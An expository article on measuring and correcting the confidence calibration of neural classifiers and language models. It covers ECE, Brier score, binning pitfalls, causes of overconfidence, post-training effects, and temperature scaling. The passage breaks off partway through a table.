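# Calibrating neural classifiers after training, and whether the methods work on language models that return only text

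## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Neural network classifiers usually attach a number between 0 and 1, called the confidence, to the class they choose. Users read the confidence as the probability that the choice is right, which is correct only if the classifier is calibrated. When a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 are right, about 95% of those with confidence 0.95 are right, and likewise for every other value. Post-hoc calibration methods correct the confidences of a trained classifier without retraining it.

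The idea of calibration is older than neural networks. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the usual calibration diagram to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920, when they began to forecast rain in percentages. Deep learning researchers took up the subject after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were mostly too confident. A hospital might let a program handle the cases it is sure of and pass the rest to a doctor, but this works only if the program's confidence matches how often it is right. The same holds for a language model that answers questions, with the added difficulty that some services return only the model's text, without probabilities.

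### From logits to a confidence

For each input, a network with K classes computes K unbounded numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier picks the class with the largest probability. That probability, here 0.67, is its top-class confidence. With two classes, a single logit is enough. It equals log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of one of the classes, so a probability of 0.5 has logit 0 and a probability of 0.95 has logit 2.94.

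Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to 1. Doubling all three logits in the example would raise the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the chosen class. A network can therefore assign the wrong confidences to its answers however accurate it is.

A language model is a classifier of the same kind. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. Softmax gives each token a probability of coming next. The program chooses one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The logarithm of a token's probability is the token log-probability. When a multiple-choice question calls for a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a confidence. Confidence in a longer answer is harder to get, because multiplying its token probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording, and a correct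 answer usually has many wordings that share the probability among them.

This complication does not affect measurement. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) point out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that top-class calibration is a two-class problem, in which each chosen answer has a confidence and a label, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every measure below needs only these pairs, whether the answers are image labels or graded sentences.

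### The definition, and the data it needs

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence p, the share of right answers among all inputs given that confidence is p. If the share is lower, the classifier is overconfident at p, and if it is higher, the classifier is underconfident. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so no single right or wrong answer can show that a confidence of 0.8 was a mistake. It also depends on the distribution of inputs, so a classifier may be calibrated on one collection of questions but not on another.

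Stricter definitions cover all the class probabilities, not just the largest. Kumar and colleagues imagine a medical system that gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of various other conditions. A doctor would want the 10% to be trustworthy too, but top-class calibration doesn't guarantee that. However, language models that answer open questions normally produce one answer with one score, so the top-class definition is the one that applies to them.

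Calibrating a classifier after training requires three separate sets of labelled examples. The training set determines the network's weights. The calibration set is used to fit a calibration map, the function that turns raw scores into corrected confidences, and the test set is used to measure the result. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. The sets are kept separate because a large network can classify nearly all of its training examples correctly, which makes a confidence close to 1 look justified on those examples. A calibration map also looks better on the examples used to fit it than on new ones.

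### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A network's confidence varies continuously, so a test set may contain no two answers with exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore usually sort the answers into M bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin $B_m$, they compute acc($B_m$), the share of answers that are right, and conf($B_m$), the average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident classifier's points lie below it. The basic diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only five answers.

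The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the n answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.75. It gets 51 of the 60 right, an accuracy of 0.85, and 26 of the 40, an accuracy of 0.65. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. Subtracting the overall accuracy, 0.77, from the average confidence, 0.87, gives the same result, but only because the classifier is overconfident in both bins. If it had gotten 34 of the 40 right, it would have been underconfident in that bin by 0.10. The ECE would still be 0.10, even though average confidence (0.87) and overall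 accuracy (0.85) would nearly agree.

ECE discards the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether confidences should be lowered or raised. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *V-ECE* that for two-class problems the error splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. In the altered example, these are 0.06 and 0.04.

For uses where one bad region is enough to do harm, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin:

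$$\text{MCE} = \max_m \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Maximum calibration error is unreliable because the worst bin is often nearly empty. Researchers who recalibrated a classifier on a five-class sentiment dataset cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.71% to 2.56%, but its maximum error rose from 27.85% to 44.75%. They judged the maximum error very sensitive to the binning and poorly suited to small test sets.

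### Proper scoring rules

ECE and MCE compare groups. Two older measures score each answer separately and then take the average, with no bins involved. The negative log-likelihood, which is also the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class of example i. When the data are only confidences and right-or-wrong marks, an answer with confidence c costs −log c if it is right and −log(1−c) if it is wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $r_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

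$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - r_i)^2$$

The 100 answers above have a Brier score of 0.1775 and an NLL of 0.565, and lower is better for both. Replacing the confidences 0.95 and 0.75 with the observed accuracies 0.85 and 0.65 would lower the scores to 0.1675 and 0.513.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability and by no other report. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If an answer is right with probability q and the forecaster reports c, the expected score is

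$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest when c equals q. Not every plausible score behaves so well. With the absolute distance |c − r| in place of the square, the expected score is a straight line in c, and a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best to report 1.

The two rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer at confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the NLL sum. At 0.9999, the Brier penalty is still about 1, but the NLL penalty has doubled to 9.2, and at exactly 1 the NLL penalty is infinite. NLL is therefore unusable without adjustment for a confidence score that can equal 1.

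### Calibration and discrimination

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and comparing two forecasters shows why that matters. Each estimates the chance that a model's answer is right, and the model is right 80% of the time. The constant forecaster reports 0.80 for every answer. The two-level forecaster reports 0.95 for 70% of the answers and 0.45 for the other 30%. These estimates are accurate, since 95% of the answers in the first group and 45% in the second are right, which makes 80% overall.

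Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but the constant forecaster doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. With the two-level forecaster, one could send the lower-confidence 30% of answers to a person and keep a set that is 95% right. The two forecasters differ in discrimination, the degree to which a score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The Brier score reflects this difference, at 0.16 for the constant forecaster and 0.7 × 0.0475 + 0.3 × 0.2475, or about 0.108, for the two-level one.

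AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The constant forecaster gets 0.5 because all its scores tie, and the two-level forecaster gets 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if 0.95 and 0.45 are replaced by 0.99 and 0.98, or by 7 and 3. A forecaster can therefore have a high AUROC even if its confidences are absurd, just as it can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidences do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

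The Brier score contains both properties, and algebra can take them apart. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with confidence $c_k$, $a_k$ their accuracy, and $a$ the overall accuracy. By the identity in the last section, each group has an expected score of $(c_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. Averaging the second term over the groups gives $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of the group accuracies, and so

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

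This is the derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which uses the meteorologists' names "reliability" and "resolution" for the first two terms. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Murphy published the split in 1973, and Bröcker showed in 2009 that every proper scoring rule has one like it. Applied to the three cases so far, it gives:

| Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
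|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 60%, 0.75 on 40% (overconfident) | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.1771 | 0.1775 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 on everything | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on 70%, 0.45 on 30% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.1600 | 0.1075 | 0.83 |

The overconfident classifier in the top row has a slightly worse Brier score than the 0.1771 it would get by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. Its confidence scores carry some information about which answers are right, but overconfidence raises the Brier score slightly more than that information lowers it.

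The split also shows the limit of post-hoc calibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) states the general result that recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration term. If the score has lost the information that separates right answers from wrong ones, no function of the score can recover it, and the only remedy is a better score. This is why the information a text-only service leaves out matters so much.

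Recalibration can greatly reduce discrimination, and calibration error alone does not reveal the loss. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reexamined a method that had done very well on calibration error. The method replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin and does not rescale the results to sum to 1. Across seven image classifiers on CIFAR-100, it cut the miscalibration term from 0.039 to 0.003, but discrimination fell from 0.702 to 0.128. The Brier score worsened from 0.327 to 0.865, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

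The Brier score can also mislead when used to compare models. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models succeed, notes that always forecasting the base rate q gives a Brier score of q(1−q). This is 0.16 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. The second score looks far better, although neither forecast contains any information about individual answers. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that high accuracy also makes ECE look better. A model that is right 97% of the time and assigns 0.99 confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.02.

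### Why the measured error depends on the bins

The examples so far have used a few exact confidence values. Real networks produce confidences across a continuous range, so the measured calibration depends partly on how the bins are chosen.

The most obvious problem with ECE is that overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) give an example in which 450 predictions with confidence 0.52 are all wrong and 550 with confidence 0.58 are all right. With ten bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where average confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. Twenty bins would separate the two groups, giving gaps of 0.52 and 0.42 and an ECE of 0.465.

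Kumar and colleagues prove that this error has a direction. With unlimited data, binning can only understate the true calibration error, because averaging inside a bin lets positive and negative gaps offset each other. They also show that for any choice of bins there is some distribution of data on which the binned error is 0 and the true error at least 0.49. That is a worst case, but the effect turns up in ordinary networks too. They recalibrated an image classifier for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and measured it on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed it to be at least twice as large. (Their main measure squares the gaps; they report the same pattern for ECE.)

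Limited data restrict how many bins are useful, because using more bins leaves fewer answers in each. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has confidence 0.80 in a bin. With 25 answers in the bin, the observed accuracy will by chance differ from 0.80 by about 0.06 on average, which adds to the ECE. With 2,500 answers, the average difference is about 0.006. Binned ECE is thus positive even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, and the excess grows as the number of answers per bin falls. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology that subtracts an estimate of this noise from the squared error. With the correction, the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in direct proportion to it.

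Berta and colleagues tested whether estimates of calibration error tend to be too high or too low in practice. They took 176 two-class classifiers, fitted a model of how accuracy varies with confidence, and drew new labels from that model, so the true error was known. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same answers overestimated the error, in 69% to 98% of the draws. Their own estimator, V-ECE, fits a correction to four fifths of the answers and measures how much it improves a suitable loss on the remaining fifth. A poor correction can only lower the estimate, so V-ECE tends to err on the low side. On the average absolute gap, however, ordinary ECE with 15 bins of equal count was statistically tied with V-ECE. A careful binned estimate therefore seems reasonably good for right-or-wrong data and test sets of roughly a thousand answers or more.

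Networks tend to give high confidences, so with 10 to 20 bins of equal width, one or two bins near 1 carry most of the weight in the calibration error. Nixon and colleagues prefer equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. When they varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, the ranking of recalibration methods was more stable with equal-count bins (an average rank correlation of 0.59) than with equal-width bins (0.37), though neither correlation is high. In a broader comparison, they ranked eight recalibration methods under 32 variants of calibration error, and the order changed drastically from one variant to another.

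### Smoothed measures

Part of the problem is in the definition of ECE and would remain even with unlimited data. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one whose label is always 0 and one whose label is always 1. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead outputs 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second, its predictions barely change and if anything improve, but its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49. The binned ECE of these new predictions depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two predictions and the binned ECE is about 0.5, while with an odd number both fall in the middle bin and it is 0.

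They propose measuring how far the predictions are from being calibrated, defined as the smallest average change that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.01. Because it is hard to compute directly, they look for measures guaranteed to stay within fixed bounds of it.

SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, is such a measure. It replaces the bins by a sliding weighted average. Each answer has a residual, $r_i - c_i$, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A bell-shaped curve $K_\sigma$ of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight leaks out of the interval, spreads the residual over nearby confidences. The measure is the total size of what remains after neighbouring residuals have partly cancelled:

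$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(r_i - c_i) \right| dt$$

A wider curve cancels more, so the value falls as σ grows and equals σ at exactly one point. SmoothECE is the value at that point, so the user has no parameter to set. It is at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. For the predictor that outputs 0.49 and 0.51, SmoothECE is about 0.06, while ECE is 0.49. In the example from Nixon and colleagues, it is about 0.10, while ten bins gave 0.003 and twenty gave 0.465.

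Smoothing removes the jumps and the arbitrary boundaries. Errors at neighbouring confidences still partly cancel, by design, because a predictor whose errors disappear after a small shift in its outputs is considered close to calibrated. Smoothing also adds no information about discrimination. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes SmoothECE plots for omitting how sharply the confidences separate the cases, which makes recalibration methods harder to compare. Błasiok and Nakkiran note that bins are adequate when a forecaster uses only a few values, since each value can have its own bin. The Finnish rain forecasters in their data, for example, used only multiples of 10%. The same applies to language models that state their confidence in round numbers.

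Most papers still report ECE, as the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes, but work on language models follows no single convention. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins alongside the Brier score, with equal-count bins and SmoothECE as checks. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses SmoothECE with the width fixed at 0.05 to stay close to binned ECE. The difference between an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.08 in another may therefore reflect different bins or test-set sizes, so it is safest to compare methods within a single study.

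## Why deep networks become overconfident

Neural networks were not always known for overconfidence. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that neural networks predicted well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. According to Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil's conference abstract (2005) of the same title, the comparison covered seven learning algorithms and seven problems, with 2,000 models for each problem. Neural networks and bagged decision trees, which average the predictions of many trees, performed best.

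In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a 5-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100. LeNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% and its confidence was far above its accuracy. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) note in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a third network, a Wide ResNet, had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. This gap of about 15 points matches its ECE of 15.0%, so nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

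The size of the contrast depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, LeNet had an ECE of 3.02% and the 110-layer ResNet had one of 4.6%. On photographs of house numbers, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.44%, but it misclassified only 1.98% of the images, and high accuracy keeps ECE low.

### Depth, width, normalization and weight decay

LeNet and ResNet differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Guo and colleagues therefore varied four properties separately:

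- **Depth.** They trained ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, each with 64 filters (learned pattern detectors) per layer. ECE grew substantially with depth.
- **Width.** With the depth fixed at 14 layers, adding filters to each layer also raised ECE. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the values inside a network during training to keep their distribution steady. It made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both high and low learning rates.
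- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, and designers had come to use less of it. In a 110-layer ResNet, more weight decay improved calibration, and the improvement continued well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality". For instance, a deeper network also fits its training data more closely, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the closer fit. But Guo and colleagues do suggest a mechanism in which the closer fit causes the overconfidence.

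### How training raises confidence

Training adjusts the logits in the direction that lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for one example is $-\log p_y$, with $p_y$ the probability of the true class. For the logit $z_y$ of that class, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = -(1 - p_y)$$

The slope is negative whenever $p_y$ is below 1, so raising the true class's logit lowers the loss even if the network already classifies the example correctly. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one. Doubling all three logits cuts the loss to 0.14, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.02 and raises the confidence to 0.98.

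Mistakes in the training set normally hold this process back, because a confident mistake costs a great deal. A large network can learn to classify nearly all of its training examples correctly, however, and then little remains to penalise high confidence. New examples are a different matter. Suppose a network gets all of its training examples right but only 80% of its test examples, and gives the same confidence to every answer in a two-class problem:

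| Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.640 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.929 |

Training raises the network's confidence toward 0.99, moving down the table, although the test loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.80. Test accuracy is 80% in every row, so a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice the overconfidence.

Guo and colleagues saw this pattern while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate after 250 passes through the data, both test error and test NLL dropped immediately. Test NLL then rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class. Stopping early would have given better probabilities but two points less accuracy, a trade most developers would refuse.

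The same mechanism fits the four experiments reasonably well. Deeper and wider networks can fit more of the training set, and weight decay penalizes the large weights that produce large logits. The effect of batch normalization is harder to explain this way, and Guo and colleagues say it is difficult to pinpoint.

### Overconfidence without a large network

Overconfidence can have causes other than memorizing the training set. Bai and colleagues studied logistic regression, a two-class model with no hidden layers, whose single logit is a weighted sum of the d input features. If some weighted sum perfectly separates the two classes in the training data, no finite weights minimize the loss, so the weights grow without limit and the predictions approach 0 and 1, as in a large network.

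Their main theorem covers the opposite case, in which the number of training examples n is much larger than d and the data really do follow a logistic model. The fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. Let σ be the function that turns a logit into a probability, $w_\star$ the true weights, $\hat{w}$ the fitted weights and θ the angle between them. For inputs with a standard normal distribution, the true frequency behind a predicted probability p is

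$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert \hat{w}\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_\star\rVert \sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

where Z is standard normal noise. If the fitted weights equal the true ones, the expression reduces to p. If they have the right length but point in a slightly wrong direction, cos θ shrinks the logit and the noise pulls the average further toward one half, so the true frequency falls below p. Fitted weights that are too long have a similar effect. Any estimate from limited data has some error in direction, and the model's confidence makes no allowance for it.

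The result assumes that there is no weight penalty and that d and n grow together. If d stays fixed while n grows, classical statistics implies that overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. Bai and colleagues also constructed a model that is underconfident at some probabilities by replacing σ with a different function. Adding parameters does not always worsen calibration, either. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point to results on logistic regression in which calibration changes non-monotonically as the number of parameters grows relative to the data.

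### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that calibration had not kept deteriorating after 2017, as would be expected if size alone produced overconfidence. Some of the most accurate models on ImageNet were also among the best calibrated, including MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, which adapts a language-model design to images. Neither uses convolutions, the sliding filters that LeNet and ResNet rely on.

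Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, but size did not explain the differences between families. At any given accuracy, Vision Transformers had lower calibration error than BiT, a family of ResNets, and changing BiT's size did not close the gap. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the gap either. After correction by the method in the next section, one BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Training for longer did make models more accurate and worse calibrated, which agrees with the mechanism above.

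On altered images, such as blurred or compressed ones, the trend with size reversed, and larger models were better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is a major cause of the differences, but the model families differ in other ways too. The safe conclusion is that the overconfidence reported in 2017 was specific to certain designs and training practices, and that a new model's calibration has to be measured.

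### Language models after pretraining

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Pretraining uses the same NLL loss, but human text can usually continue in several ways, so even a very large model still assigns high probability to tokens that turn out to be wrong. The loss therefore continues to penalize confident mistakes.

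Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and read each model's confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt contained a few solved examples. It became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because even the largest model was biased against choosing that answer.

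These results concern next-token calibration, which is enough when one token is the whole answer. For open questions, what matters is answer-level calibration, in which the confidence belongs to the meaning of an answer and not to its wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.3 and "Lyon" with probability 0.2. No single wording has a probability above 0.5, but the answer Paris has a probability of 0.8. In general, the probability of an answer a to a question x is the sum over all texts t that express it:

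$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{t \text{ expresses } a} p(t \mid x)$$

There are far too many possible texts to compute this sum directly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* estimates it by drawing 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. In most settings, a second language model helps with the grouping. The largest group is taken as the answer, and its share of the responses as the confidence. The study ran more than 650 such evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Model size made little difference, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' tests.

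This is surprising, because pretraining has no explicit objective for whole answers. The paper's explanation starts with a model that is right 60% of the time when its answer-level confidence is 70%. Shifting some probability away from its favourite answers in those cases would lower its loss. With two competing answers, the average loss would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. If pretraining finds such easy improvements, none should be left at the end. However, the shift is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before writing its first token.

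The paper proves that a model is calibrated at the answer level exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. It supports the other steps with weaker proofs and an experiment. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers to school mathematics problems. The models that learned this well were also better calibrated.

Calibration over a single token or a short answer does not extend to long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average uncertainty about each token it generates with its average loss on human text, which are equal in a calibrated model. In base models the uncertainty was higher and kept growing as the text got longer, because each unusual token becomes part of the input for the next one. Scale does little to reduce this underconfidence.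 At the rate typical for ordinary prose, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take about ten billion times as much data, though the improvement was faster for computer code.

### Reasoning before the answer

Models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps first, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The explanation above depends on a model being able to predict its answer before it begins, and a model that needs the steps to find the answer cannot do that.

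*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found poor calibration in this setting. Base models that were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts and makes assorted errors in the other 20. Its most common answer is right, but its confidence, measured as that answer's share of the attempts, is only 60%. If most problems look like this, accuracy is close to 100% and average confidence is far lower. When models with further training after pretraining reasoned, they were underconfident on school problems but overconfident on a set made up mainly of competition problems, so neither raising nor lowering confidence works for reasoning in general.

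When a language model reasons before answering, the next-token probability of its final answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is correct. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so a probability near 1 mostly shows that the answer follows from the reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

### What post-training changes

The models people use have gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example replies, and continues with training on rewards or preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model trained on people's judgements scores the assistant's replies, and the assistant learns to produce replies that score highly.

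OpenAI published an early comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, the base model's confidences generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Only OpenAI could make this comparison, since it did not release the base model.

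Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated it on six models whose base and post-trained versions are both public. They tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Their results on MMLU, with confidence taken from the option letters, were:

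| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, post-trained with chat template | Accuracy, first and last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% → 58% |
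| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% → 74% |

Post-training raised ECE by 0.13 on average and the chat template added another 0.03, while accuracy improved slightly. Calibration worsened more in the smaller model of each family. The small Gemma model's final ECE is about as high as it can be, because a model that is right 58% of the time and always fully certain has a top-class ECE of 0.42. The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but such a model would score only 0.21 on that measure, so the published values appear to cover only the chosen answer. All six models are open-weight and date from 2024 and 2025, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer commercial models.

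The likely cause is that rewards, unlike NLL, are not a proper scoring rule. Suppose two answers to a question have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. A model minimises its expected NLL by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it instead gets 1 point for a right answer and gives the first answer with probability π, its expected reward is 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π), which is highest when π is 1 and the model always gives the first answer. Kadavath and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions toward whatever earns the most reward. The reward itself can also encourage overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues showing that the models that score replies often give confident ones higher scores, whether or not they are right.

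A comparison of three related models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* supports this account. A Mistral base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, both trained with NLL, were fairly well calibrated at the level of whole answers. A version with additional training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, however, and supervised fine-tuning may sometimes harm calibration too. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found excessive certainty after both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

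In one experiment, the prompt described a person blindly drawing a marble from 98 blue and 99 red ones, and GPT-4o had to complete the sentence with the colour. The correct probability of red is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. A high token probability can therefore show only that the model tends strongly towards one continuation.

Calibration still varies widely among popular models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time when it gave them a probability of about 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

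This harm is reversible to the extent that the probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones. They evidently did in Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models, since dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests. Confidences at the top of the scale are harder to repair. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o returned a confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. A calibration map that takes only this number as input must give all of those answers the same corrected confidence.

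## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by one number, the calibration temperature T. Guo and colleagues proposed the method for deep networks in 2017, and Kadavath and colleagues used it with T = 2.5. The term comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's states, and a higher temperature spreads the probability over more states.

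### The procedure

1. Run the trained network on a calibration set and record the logits and the true class of each example.
2. Find the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on those examples when all their logits are divided by it.
3. Divide the logits of every later input by this T before applying softmax.

The corrected probability of class k is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

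For an input with logits 4, 2 and 1, different temperatures give these probabilities:

| T | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
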